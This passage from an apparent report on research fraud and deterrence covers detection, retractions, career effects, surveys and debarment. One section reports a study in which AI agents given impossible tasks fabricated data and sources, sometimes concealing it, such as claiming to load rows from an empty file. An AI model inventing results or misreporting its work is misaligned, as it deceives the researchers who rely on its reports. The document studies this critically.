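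A reference lookup also can't show whether a real article supports the claim it is cited for, or whether the author did the experiment. Someone who invents a dataset and cites only real papers would pass.

### When AI systems invent data unasked

The experimenters in these tests asked for the fakes. AI systems that carry out research tasks on their own also invent data without being asked, which Yang and colleagues set out to measure.

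Researchers wrote 33 research tasks in which, by their account, the only honest response was to admit that the task could not be completed. In one, the data file contained column headings but no data. They gave each task to seven AI models, which could run code, read files and write reports. Human annotators then checked the reports and logs against lists of violations prepared in advance.

Of the 231 runs, 36 (15.6%) ended in explicit misconduct. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had one such run out of 33 and Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12, with the other models in between. Yang and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 34.2%, but it includes work that was merely flawed. Neither figure is an estimate of how often AI invents results in ordinary research, because most real tasks can be completed honestly.

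On the task with the empty file, Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then named machines that did not exist and recommended a maintenance schedule for them. In another task, Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It filled the gaps with a specific centrifuge speed and solvent, and attributed them to the scientific literature.

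The original instructions forbade the models to stop, ask for help or report failure. Such instructions would be unusual for a research assistant, so Yang and colleagues repeated the three tasks that had missing data, with and without them, in 63 runs each.

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Did so without disclosing it | 20.6% | 3.2% |

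Without the pressure, the models invented data almost as often but usually admitted it. Yang and colleagues also write that every model invented data in all three tasks, but this contradicts their own counts, in which over 40% of the runs did not end with invented data.

A misconduct committee's decision could depend on whether the AI disclosed that it invented the data. If the AI's report states that the data are synthetic and the researcher publishes them as real, it is hard to call this an honest mistake. If the report conceals the invention, the researcher may well have been fooled. The threat of punishment can't deter the software, but it might persuade the researcher to open the data file, and anyone who did so in the first example would see that the file was empty.

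This check is hard to automate. When Yang and colleagues gave a language model the checklists and either the final report or the full log of the run, its judgements were still less than 85% accurate.

### What missing files can still reveal

To counter AI-made fakes, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require provenance records, such as uncropped original images, and check the metadata, the hidden data that shows when and how a device recorded an image.

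Some of the best evidence for looking at raw data predates chatbots. A Peer Review Congress abstract describes complaints to journals about suspicious papers. Editors shared 18 sets of the authors' original data with the person who had complained, and 14 showed signs of possible fabrication, mostly repeated strings of numbers. These papers were already under suspicion, so the proportion among ordinary papers would be much lower.

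The journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44% of them, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. For nine months from June 2023, the journal requested patient-level data and code for every randomised trial it sent for peer review (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

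When researchers refuse to share their data, or can't, that is also some evidence of fraud. In Markowitz's sample, the odds that a fraudulent paper had open data were a bit more than a third of the odds for a genuine one. But in many fields most honest papers don't have open data either, and honest researchers can lose data when computers fail or when people leave laboratories without labelling their files.

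A request for files therefore has the same base-rate problem as a detector. Suppose 90% of fabricators and 5% of honest authors cannot produce their original files. If the journal in the first example asked all 1,000 authors, 67 would fail to produce them, and again only 27% of those 67 would be fabricators.

The request is much more useful as a second step. If the journal made it only for the 67 papers that its detector had flagged, about 16 fabricators and two or three honest authors would be unable to respond, so about 87% of those still under suspicion would be fabricators. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, and the percentages are illustrative.

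Some fabricators would respond with fake files. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient records can look plausible enough to escape automated checks. But fabricators would still have to make the files match the paper and any records other people hold, such as a hospital's admissions list or the log of a shared instrument.

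## What retraction studies show

A retraction usually means that somebody detected a problem and persuaded a journal to act, and it also penalizes the authors. Retractions are far more common than federal misconduct findings. The Retraction Watch database lists more than 64,000 retractions, while ORI usually makes about ten findings a year. But journals also retract papers for honest mistakes. Most research on retractions covers papers published before ChatGPT was released.

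### Most suspect papers stay in print

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) estimated how often journals retract papers produced by organised fraud. They merged several lists of suspected paper-mill products, which specialists usually find by looking for unexpected similarities between papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspect papers that the team could match to a publication database (8,589 of 29,956). The team expects journals to eventually retract only about 25%, because suspect papers are multiplying faster than retractions.

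The true share of all paper-mill products retracted is probably lower, since most experts think the vast majority remain undetected. Even when the evidence against a paper is strong, journals often don't retract it. Richardson and colleagues also examined 2,213 papers that critics had flagged for sharing images with other papers, and journals had retracted only 34.1% of them.

According to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), suspected paper-mill products doubled every 1.5 years (about 59% growth a year), retracted papers every 3.3 years (23%), and all scientific papers every 15 years (5%). These calculations used data through 2020, so paper mills were growing quickly before ChatGPT existed, and the figures don't measure what AI has added since.

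Most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten papers. Paper mills reuse images, so one exposed paper can lead investigators to many others, and a customer can be caught because the mill was careless with someone else's paper. A researcher who generates a single paper with a chatbot avoids that risk.

Some fraud also involves journal editors, and a detector is not much use if the editor who reads its results is complicit. Richardson and colleagues looked for editors at *PLOS ONE* whose accepted papers were later retracted or publicly criticized more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45 people, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Part of this concentration comes from the method, because the team used retractions to choose the editors. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted, which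 is harder to explain innocently.

Penalties against journals can shift the trade in guaranteed publication to other journals. The company ARDA advertises guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. The database Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-listed journals that ARDA had advertised in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus-listed journals. ARDA took a group of the dropped journals off its website and added new ones.

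### From six weeks to four years

The delay before a retraction depends heavily on the publisher. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society whose retractions are nearly all of conference papers, and 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS, which publishes *PLOS ONE*. Seven of the other eight publishers had medians between 480 and 940 days.

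Most of these delays are shorter than the five years or more that recent federal findings took. The fabricator in the earlier example, who discounts the future at 10% a year, would treat a loss of 100 as a loss of about 86 if it came after Elsevier's median delay of 558 days, and about 66 if it came after PLoS's median delay.

Retraction rates vary widely between publishers. Elsevier has retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers since 1997, and Hindawi about 320. Hindawi's rate reflects mass retractions of paper-mill products around the time the publisher Wiley bought it. Part of this 80-fold gap presumably comes from how hard each publisher looked for problems, since their authors' honesty is unlikely to differ that much.

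Oppenlaender also found that of 148,508 people with at least one retraction, 89.5% had exactly one and only 13 had 50 or more. Joachim Boldt has the most, with 129 across three publishers. So journals sometimes review a researcher's whole output.

### Are AI-related retractions faster?

Sokolov found in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* that 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 carried Retraction Watch's tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. None of these came from Hindawi, so its mass retractions do not explain the figure. But the tag can cover chatbot prose as well as invented results, and one retraction can carry several tags, so the share that involved AI-assisted fabrication could be much smaller.

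The wording of retracted papers also suggests some link with AI. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 15.8% of papers retracted in 2024 used at least one of 12 terms associated with chatbots in the title or abstract, compared with 8.1% of published papers. This doesn't show why journals retracted those papers, since many honest authors use chatbots to translate or edit their work. The reason is sometimes clearer, as when the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a case study for AI-manipulated imagery, according to Retraction Watch.

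*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026), a preprint on 3,974 retracted papers, reports a median delay of about 600 days for AI-driven retractions in China and India. It reports more than 1,300 days for the US and Japan, where retractions more often involve problems with data or images. The preprint's own tables give little support for the idea that journals retract AI fakes twice as fast, which would partly make up for how easy the fakes are to produce.

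The 600-day figure comes from the medians of a few universities where the AI tag was a leading reason for retraction, such as 632 days at Saveetha University in India and 574.5 at Shandong First Medical University in China. The preprint does not report a median for papers with that tag. The tag was also a leading reason at Sichuan Normal University, where the median was 1,238 days, though the text wrongly places it between 570 and 640. The median was 850 days for China as a whole and 672 for all the papers in the study. Retractions in Russia had a median of 490 days, and their main causes were unrelated to AI.

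Retractions in the AI cases also look faster than they are because the papers are recent. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so by the end of 2025 no paper written with it could have been in print for more than about 1,130 days, and no retraction could have taken 1,300. Suppose that 40% of the AI fakes that journals eventually retract take 500 days and the other 60% take 2,000. The true median is 2,000 days, but anyone checking after three years would see only the fast cases and report a median of 500.

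Some of the papers were probably not produced by modern AI. The preprint selected AI-related papers by retraction date rather than publication date. Sichuan Normal's retracted papers had a median delay of 1,238 days, so at least half must have come out before ChatGPT. Computer-generated content in papers that old may have come from cruder software that disguises copied text by swapping in synonyms, producing phrases that readers can easily spot, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

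The preprint suggests that journals are catching the low-quality fakes and missing the better ones, and that publishers find many of the fakes they catch in bulk, when they audit a special issue. So the faster figure probably describes crude text from paper mills, observed over too short a period for the slow cases to appear. It doesn't show how long the postdoc's generated blot would survive, and the detection experiments suggest that the blot could outlast a spliced one.

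Authors who include unchecked AI output have had even less reason to fear retraction. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,810 papers with fabricated references, including 79 systematic reviews. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers. None of the retractions were for the fake references, and none of the corrections fixed them. The systematic reviews are the most worrying because ORI can treat invented references in a review as fabricated data.

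### More fraud or more detection?

The number of retractions depends on how many bad papers there are, how likely somebody is to detect each one and how likely the journal is to act. Suppose journals retract 2% of 10,000 fakes, or 200 papers. Retractions would double to 400 if the number of fakes doubled, but also if journals retracted 4% of the same 10,000. A fabricator's risk of retraction stays the same in the first case and doubles in the second, so a rising total could mean deterrence is unchanged or improving. Often both the number of fakes and the share retracted will have risen.

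Mass retractions also make trends harder to interpret, because a publisher that clears a backlog can produce a spike years after the fraud. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the publisher MDPI's blog, warns that mass retractions may skew the data. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) reports that retractions are growing faster than publications and attributes this mainly to systematic fraud, including paper mills and AI-generated content. Fraud may well be the main cause, but the growth rate alone is not enough to establish that.

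Richardson and colleagues compared closely related subfields of RNA biology, using published corrections as a rough measure of how closely people reread the literature. Correction rates were similar across the subfields, between 1.5% and 2.5%, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for microRNAs and cancer. If similar correction rates indicate similar scrutiny, most of that difference comes from fraud. The method is imperfect because people who hunt for paper mills concentrate on fields where they expect to find them. The team also accepts that organised fraud may always have been widespread and only recently become visible.

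A better method is to apply the same check to every year's papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how a group led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University did this for references. About one in 2,828 papers in the PubMed database cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Greater vigilance by journals can't explain this tenfold rise, since the count doesn't depend on journals noticing anything. However, the count mostly measures carelessness, and invented data or images would be much harder to count this way.

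Software-based estimates of the total amount of fraud have the base-rate problem described earlier. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* cites a machine-learning model that flagged about 10% of all cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 as possible paper-mill products. Even a small false-alarm rate would account for a good part of that 10%.

### What exposure does to a career

Four studies followed researchers after a misconduct finding or a retraction. Barbara Redman and Jon Merz published the earliest in 2008, and Katsnelson's *Does fraud mean career death?* reported its main results. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) counted papers and grants before and after ORI findings. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) measured citations to authors' earlier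 work. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) examined when authors stopped publishing.

| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redman and Merz | 37 scientists with ORI findings from 1994 to 2001 | None | Output fell from 2.1 to 1.0 papers a year, and 12 stopped publishing |
| Stern and colleagues, on output | 35 investigators with ORI findings | None | Output fell by a median of 91.8% |
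| Stern and colleagues, on funding | Investigators with ORI findings from 1997 to 2007 | None | Total NIH funding fell by 70.5% between the five years before and the five years after |
| Azoulay and colleagues | 376 US medical school faculty with a retraction | 759 faculty who published in the same journals | Citations to earlier work fell by 10.7% |
| Memon and colleagues | 14,579 authors of papers retracted from 1990 to 2015 | Similar authors without a retraction, for 2,743 of them | Retracted authors left publishing earlier |

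Redman and Merz found that many careers survived a misconduct finding, though the damage was serious. They traced 28 of 43 scientists with ORI findings against them, according to Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008). Of the 23 who had worked at universities, ten were still in academia and eight had moved to industry. Plagiarists were the most likely to recover, so fabricators probably did worse than the group as a whole. Only seven people agreed to detailed interviews, and Redman thought they were "probably survivors".

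Stern and colleagues found a steeper decline. Of 44 faculty members who had published in the three years before ORI's report, 24 published nothing in the three years after it. This search used each researcher's name and institution, so it may have missed people who changed institutions. But a second search that didn't depend on institution produced the 91.8% drop in the table.

Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the decline would have happened anyway. NIH funding was already falling before ORI published its findings. The university's investigation may have caused this early drop, or, as Stern and colleagues also suggest, funding trouble may have made misconduct more tempting. Debarment accounts for some of the later drop.

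Azoulay and colleagues isolated the effect of reputation better. They looked only at papers that scientists had published before their retractions, since later losing a grant or a laboratory can't change the quality of those papers. They also left out papers on the same topic as the retracted one, in case the whole topic had become less popular. The control authors had published articles next to the retracted ones in the same journal issues.

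Citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by 17.6% after a retraction for misconduct and by 8.2% after one for a mistake. Among the misconduct cases, eminent scientists lost more than others. Azoulay and colleagues explain these differences with a model in which readers update their opinion of a scientist after each retraction. For example, readers might start out 90% sure that a scientist is reliable. If unreliable scientists have retractions for mistakes twice as often as reliable ones, one such retraction lowers that confidence to 82%. If they have retractions for misconduct ten times as often, one of those lowers it from 90% to 47%.

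A vague retraction notice may soften the penalty, because readers can't tell a fabricator from someone who made a mistake. Retraction Watch's database labels the notices for 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as having limited or no information. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that only 7% of the notices in a sample of 12,651 older retractions cited fabrication or falsification of data. It also reports that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers still received citations a year or more after retraction, so an author may keep some of the credit.

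Retractions also harm people who may have done nothing wrong. Only 24 of the 376 faculty members in Azoulay and colleagues' sample were clearly blamed in retraction notices and related documents. The sample excluded students and postdocs, who may suffer more. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Ginger Jin and colleagues in which senior authors mostly escaped the consequences of a retraction, while their junior co-authors often suffered heavily.

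Memon and colleagues also found that authors early in their careers were much more likely to leave publishing. They report that 45.9% of authors with a retraction who had stopped publishing by 2020 left in the year of the retraction or the year before. This figure is easy to misread as a share of all authors with a retraction. Some of those who left the year before may have been students who had graduated and found other jobs.

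In their statistical model, authors left at about 5.7 times the rate after a retraction as before it. This probably overstates the effect, because every author had to be active when the retracted paper came out, so few could have left before the retraction. The comparison with similar authors is fairer because both authors in each pair published in the year the retracted paper came out. It also shows that authors with retractions left sooner.

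The gap between authors with a retraction and similar authors without one was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online, but about three quarters of retracted papers attracted none in the six months before and after retraction. Authors who kept publishing after a retraction gained more new collaborators than similar authors without one.

Memon and colleagues excluded bulk retractions and anyone with more than one retraction. Their results therefore don't cover most customers of paper mills or people with many fabricated papers, the two groups that AI fabrication may expand most. A researcher whose paper is retracted in a batch of 200 with identical notices may suffer much less than a professor whose single retraction makes the news.

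### Why damaged careers don't prove deterrence

These studies help estimate L, the loss to someone who is caught. They can't show general deterrence, because none of them measured whether other researchers fabricated less.

Suppose that 90% of exposed fabricators lose a career worth 100, and that exposure is immediate. If half of all fabricators are exposed, the expected loss is 45, far more than the net gain of 9.5 from the AI-made paper in the earlier example. If one in 1,000 is exposed, the expected loss is only 0.09, so the threat has almost no deterrent effect. In both cases, a study of exposed researchers would find that 90% lost their careers.

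According to Richardson and colleagues' results, a paper that specialists suspect has about a 29% chance of being retracted. If the retraction came after two years and the author lost a whole career, specialists would have to suspect about 40% of fakes to deter that AI-made paper. If the author lost half a career, specialists would have to suspect about 80%. The career studies suggest that the loss is often less than a whole career, especially for senior authors and for retractions that nobody notices.

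Colleagues may also learn from researchers whose careers recover after misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues describe Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher whom NIH censured for serious misconduct in 1987. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received NIH funding again, but he became medical director of a cholesterol centre in the same city and was still doing research in 2014. Some of his former colleagues might have taken this as a warning, while others might have concluded that a researcher can rebuild a career after being sanctioned.

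A real test of deterrence would use random checks of raw data to compare researchers who saw a colleague exposed for fabrication with similar researchers who didn't. Retractions would be a poor outcome measure, because a scandal also makes everyone nearby look harder for fabrication.

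## What researchers say would deter them

A simpler way to study deterrence is to ask researchers what would stop them or their colleagues from cheating. Paul Burke, a marketing professor in Sydney, and three coauthors did this in *What drives academic research misconduct?*, a 2026 study of researchers in Australia, the United States and Europe. Burke thinks most misconduct is something much milder than fabrication, such as rerunning an experiment that did not support the hypothesis, so the results may not fully apply to people who invent data.

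### Trading off eleven factors

Burke and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between situations that differ in several ways at once. In Times Higher Education's *Compliance ‘more important than education’ on research ethics* (2026), Burke explains that people who rate factors one at a time tend to say "everything's important". Choosing between situations forces them to rank one factor above another.

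Here is an invented example that uses four of the study's 11 factors.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for misconduct | Written reprimand | Dismissal |
| Integrity training | Every year | None |
| Chance of an investigation | Low | Low |
| Pressure to publish | High | High |

Suppose a survey asks which of two projects is more likely to involve misconduct: project A, where the penalty is mild, or project B, where researchers lack training. Someone who picks A thinks a mild penalty encourages misconduct more than a lack of training does. Once respondents have made many such choices between different combinations of factors, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate a weight for each factor. If the mild penalty has a weight of 1.0 and the lack of training 0.3, the odds that a respondent picks A are e^(1.0 − 0.3), or about 2 to 1.

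The University of Technology Sydney reports that respondents thought misconduct was significantly more likely when penalties were weak, an investigation was unlikely, and the harm seemed minimal. The factors that mattered least were the complexity of the research, the involvement of experts, and researchers' exposure to formal training and policies.

Weights like these depend on the options that respondents see, and the step from a reprimand to dismissal is much larger than the step from no training to an annual workshop. The result suggests that weak penalties are a problem, but not that making heavy penalties heavier would help, and research on crime suggests that doing so would achieve little.

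The size of the sample is unclear. The university reports more than 900 researchers and Times Higher Education about 750, perhaps because some people did not finish. The university says around a third of respondents had felt pressure to break the rules, while the magazine says 43%.

Burke and colleagues found three groups with different views. Experienced researchers put more weight on penalties and the likelihood of an investigation. Early-career researchers cared most about bad behaviour by senior academics, which 38% of all respondents said they had observed. Mid-career researchers in science and engineering emphasised peer pressure, mentoring and the perceived impact of misconduct.

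The postdoc with the fake blot would probably belong to the early-career group, whereas the best evidence for penalties comes from senior researchers. Penalties could still affect junior researchers indirectly, if they make senior ones behave better.

### What researchers say they would do themselves

Burke's respondents judged when misconduct is likely, not what would deter them. *Rational Choice and Moral Decision-Making in Research* (Gordon, 2014) asked people about their own conduct. In 2012, Gordon surveyed 581 academics, nearly all psychologists and sociologists, at 40 US research universities. They read nine scenarios about a young academic who needs publications to get tenure. For each, they estimated how likely they were to do the same, how wrong it was, how likely others were to notice, and what would happen if others noticed.

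In the fabrication scenario, a psychologist finds that his assistants probably recorded one round of observations wrongly. Without that round his results are not significant, so he makes up the scores, using his best guess of what they should have been. Respondents put their own chance of doing this at 3.5% on average, compared with 39% for adding a senior colleague to a paper's author list to win his favour.

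Their other estimates for the fabrication scenario were much less reassuring.

| Event | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A colleague notices | 31.9% |
| A publisher notices | 18.3% |
| An administrator or oversight committee notices | 15.7% |
| If caught: shame | 91.0% |
| If caught: censure on file | 62.9% |
| If caught: suspension from research | 45.8% |
| If caught: dismissal | 28.4% |
| If caught: arrest and prosecution | 5.2% |

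Some respondents wrote that they did not know which administrator or committee the question meant, so they had presumably never met anyone whose job was to check.

These averages give a rough estimate of the chance of losing a job over invented data. If publishers and administrators notice only what colleagues also notice, the chance of detection is 32%, and the chance of detection followed by dismissal is about 9%. If the three groups notice independently, those chances are 53% and 15%. In the earlier example, deterring a single AI-made fake required a combined chance of more than 15.3%. Yet most of these academics said they would almost certainly not fabricate, so fear of dismissal is probably not what stops them.

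Gordon's statistical analysis supports this. In all nine scenarios, people who thought an act was more wrong said they were less likely to do it. Expecting to feel shame and embarrassment also made people less likely to say they would do it in eight of the scenarios. The expected chance of detection had a significant effect in only one scenario, about taking first authorship from students, where people who expected detection were slightly more likely to say they would do it.

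Penalties imposed by other people had a significant effect in three scenarios, including fabrication, but the effect depended on moral judgement. In the fabrication scenario, the change in a person's stated likelihood for each extra percentage point of expected sanctions was

−0.50 + 0.10 × J

where J is how wrong the person thinks the act is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). If expected sanctions rise by 10 points, someone who sees nothing wrong with inventing the scores becomes 4 points less likely to do it. Someone who rates it 4 becomes 1 point less likely, and someone who rates it 5 does not change at all.

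This fits the deterrence model's idea that penalties matter only to people without a strong enough moral objection. But about 94% of respondents rated the fabrication 4 or 5 and only about 30 people did not, so the 4-point effect is mostly an extrapolation from everyone else's answers.

Another of Gordon's scenarios comes closer to AI-assisted falsification. A researcher lets a postdoc use new software to make brain scans look more interesting, as long as the changes are hard to detect. The estimated effects of sanctions were similar to those for fabrication but were not statistically significant.

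Penalties came out near the top in Burke's study but mattered little in Gordon's. The methods differ, since Burke and colleagues varied the penalties, while Gordon compared people who already held different expectations. But I suspect the results differ mainly because people tend to explain other researchers' conduct by incentives and their own by principles. If so, conscience may restrain researchers more than Burke's respondents thought and less than Gordon's did.

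### The penalties that NSF Fellows favour

Young engineers and computer scientists also reported less misconduct in their own research than they suspected among researchers in general. In *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, Roy and Edwards (2023) surveyed 244 winners of NSF's graduate research fellowships. Of these, 61% thought that more than a tenth of all researchers commit misconduct at least once in their careers, but only nine (3.7%) said they had taken part in research that involved misconduct.

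Roy and Edwards also asked what should happen to guilty researchers, depending on the harm they had done. The Fellows answered in their own words, and the numbers in brackets show how many gave each answer.

| Harm | Most common answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting the scientific record | Retraction or correction (85) | Dismissal or loss of tenure (61) | Permanent public record of the misconduct (36) |
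| Wasting taxpayers' money | Loss of funding or awards (50) | Ban from government funding (46) | Dismissal or loss of tenure (31) |
| Harming the public | Legal charges or a criminal investigation (118) | Dismissal or loss of tenure (59) | Prison (29) |

Many of these penalties are harsher than the three years of supervision that ORI often imposes. However, the Fellows were saying what offenders deserve, and these penalties may not deter anyone.

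Only 36.5% of these respondents had ever heard of research misconduct in their field, and a penalty cannot deter people who never hear of it. Only 31% said they would report a researcher they suspected, and 61% did not know whether they would. If many other researchers would answer the same way, colleagues may be less of a threat to a fabricator than Gordon's respondents assumed, because those who notice a fake may not report it.

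One Fellow said they would fabricate or falsify data to win funding or a publication in a top journal, and another 26 were unsure. More said they would give in to pressure from an adviser. Eighteen said they would and 87 were unsure, although that question gave fairly mild examples, such as throwing out bad data. This supports Burke's finding that junior researchers follow their seniors.

The survey also included a question about whether respondents had lied in it. Six Fellows said they had, and another 98 said they had been tempted to. Only nine people admitted any part in misconduct, so six dishonest respondents could change that figure a lot.

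### What Dutch researchers expect from reviewers

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used a method called randomised response to deal with dishonest answers. In one common version, each respondent privately rolls a die. One number means "say yes", another means "say no", and the other four mean "tell the truth". Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession, but the researchers can still estimate how many people are guilty. If 19.5% say yes, 16.7 points come from people the die told to say yes. The other 2.8 points come from the two thirds who told the truth, so about 4% of people are guilty.

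The Dutch survey had 6,813 respondents from every field. In the previous three years, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data, and 8.3% had fabricated or falsified data. By comparison, *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites meta-analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so ordinary surveys may miss many offenders.

Respondents who thought reviewers were likely to detect bad practice were less likely to have fabricated or falsified. Each one-standard-deviation increase in that belief was associated with about 37% lower odds, which would reduce a rate of 8.3% to 5.4%. Expecting collaborators to detect bad practice made no clear difference. Publication pressure was associated with more questionable practices, such as selective citation, but had no clear link with fabrication or falsification.

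This is the best survey evidence that the perceived chance of detection matters, because it concerns what people had done rather than what they imagined doing. But the low expectation of detection may be a result of the fabrication, since a researcher who got invented data past reviewers has learned that reviewers miss things. The survey's questions about detection also concerned questionable practices, not invented data, and none of its scales measured how severe respondents expected penalties to be.

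If the belief does deter people, AI could weaken it. Peer reviewers did badly in Luo and colleagues' test of altered images, and a researcher who knows this has good reason to expect less from them.

Penalties need to influence researchers who fabricate or are close to doing so, but averages from surveys such as Burke's mostly reflect everyone else. If 4.3% of researchers fabricate, as in the Dutch estimate, a sample of 900 would contain about 39 fabricators.

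### AI use and the fear of exposure

Early-career researchers use AI the most. In a March 2026 survey by the publisher Springer Nature, with 10,480 responses, about 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience often used AI to find information and edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 or more years' experience (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). These are legitimate uses, but the figures suggest that the people with the most practice at using AI are in the group that Burke found most influenced by senior colleagues.

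Recent surveys of AI use have mostly asked whether researchers disclose it, not whether they fear punishment for faking data with it. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports on 110 researchers who used generative AI, 75 of whom had not disclosed it. Of those 75, 45 thought their use was too minor to mention, and 14 did not know how or where to disclose it. Twelve (16%) worried about how others would see the disclosure, which is a much weaker concern than fear of a misconduct finding.

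Many researchers seem comfortable not disclosing their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career respondents had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done this but would be willing to.

Disclosure norms vary by field. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report on another Springer Nature survey, in which a third of respondents had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing. In medicine, 70% always disclosed it and only 9% never did. The publisher was promoting a new journal for AI-assisted research, and respondents may exaggerate their own openness.

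Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools. One in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals that required disclosure and those that did not.

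He and Bu suggest, though they did not measure it, that authors don't disclose AI use because they fear stricter scrutiny, biased reviews or a damaged reputation. A critic named Glynn told The Scientist that he would not call non-disclosure cautious but "would describe it as a lie". Both may be true, since people often lie out of fear. If fear is the main reason, harsher treatment of AI misuse could make honest users hide their use too, and editors would then learn even less from disclosures.

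Gordon's results suggest that penalties might work better against undisclosed AI use than against fabrication, because fewer people think undisclosed use is seriously wrong. But a rule alone seems to do little. By contrast, most academics already agree that generating images with AI is unacceptable, according to Library Learning Space's (2025) summary of the *Nature* survey. The postdoc with the fake blot would therefore be breaking a norm that most colleagues share, and a new penalty would add little deterrence.

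Knowing the rules does not seem to deter people from using AI either. *The Use and Perceptions of AI Chatbots in Medical Research* surveyed 434 medical researchers in Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Tunisia and England in 2023 and 2024. Those who knew of guidelines on AI were more likely to use chatbots, probably because people who use a tool are more likely to look up its rules.

Ignorance of the risks is a bigger problem for unchecked AI output. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of 373 medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found that 40.2% regularly used AI but had never heard that it can invent references. Another 27.9% knew that AI makes mistakes but had not considered that references could be among them. Many of them could therefore have a defence under ORI's recklessness test.

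Burke told Times Higher Education that it is pointless to give senior academics another workshop on ethical conduct, because they already know what is appropriate. He is probably right about deliberate fabrication, but a third of the faculty members in the Pakistani survey had never heard of invented references, so some senior academics still have something to learn about unchecked AI output.

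## Debarment, repayment and prosecution as deterrents

Surveys record what researchers say about penalties. A stronger test would compare fabrication rates across countries with lighter and heavier penalties, and before and after a penalty increases. Few studies of the heaviest penalties come close to that test, and those discussed here did not examine AI-assisted fabrication separately.

### What happens to debarred researchers

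Debarment may remove an offender from public funding, discourage that person from reoffending and warn others. Researchers have measured only the first of these effects, and their estimates are rough.

The 70.5% fall in NIH funding that Stern and colleagues found after ORI findings largely reflects the removal of sanctioned researchers. Kyle Galbraith, a research integrity officer at the University of Illinois, traced a larger group of 284 researchers whom HHS had sanctioned over 25 years and found that 47.2% were still publishing, according to The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million*. A reader who went through Galbraith's tables commented on Retraction Watch (2017) that HHS had debarred 152 of the 284, and that only 17 of the 284 later won new NIH grants.

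Most federal bans last only a few years, so many of the 152 must have been free to apply again long before Galbraith looked. The bans alone can't explain why so few of them won new grants. Lost jobs and damaged reputations probably kept out more of them than the bans did, and some were junior staff who might never have led a grant anyway.

Late bans, like the one on the former technician Ryan Evanoff, take very little away from the people banned. Ariel Fernández's ban runs until late March 2041, according to Chemistry World's *Physical chemist receives 15-year US federal research funding ban*, but he was not debarred during the 15 years after he left Rice, when he was more likely to want a federal grant.

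Debarment's effect on repeat misconduct is harder to judge, because debarred researchers have fewer chances to reoffend. Undark's *Repeat Offenders* (2018) describes several people who reoffended after an earlier investigation. One of them, Ricky Malhotra, was supposed to produce 90 images from 45 experiments at the University of Michigan, but login records showed that he had used the imaging machine only twice in a year. When he confessed in November 2007, he already had a job at the University of Chicago, according to his LinkedIn profile. There he manipulated data in an NIH grant application, a progress report and a paper. ORI announced its findings in 2016.

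Malhotra was not under debarment when he reoffended, so his case is not evidence against debarment as a deterrent. But it does weaken the argument that exposure is itself a quick punishment. Michigan kept its investigation confidential and told his former supervisor to give prospective employers only his dates of employment, so his reputation could not suffer among people who hadn't heard about his misconduct.

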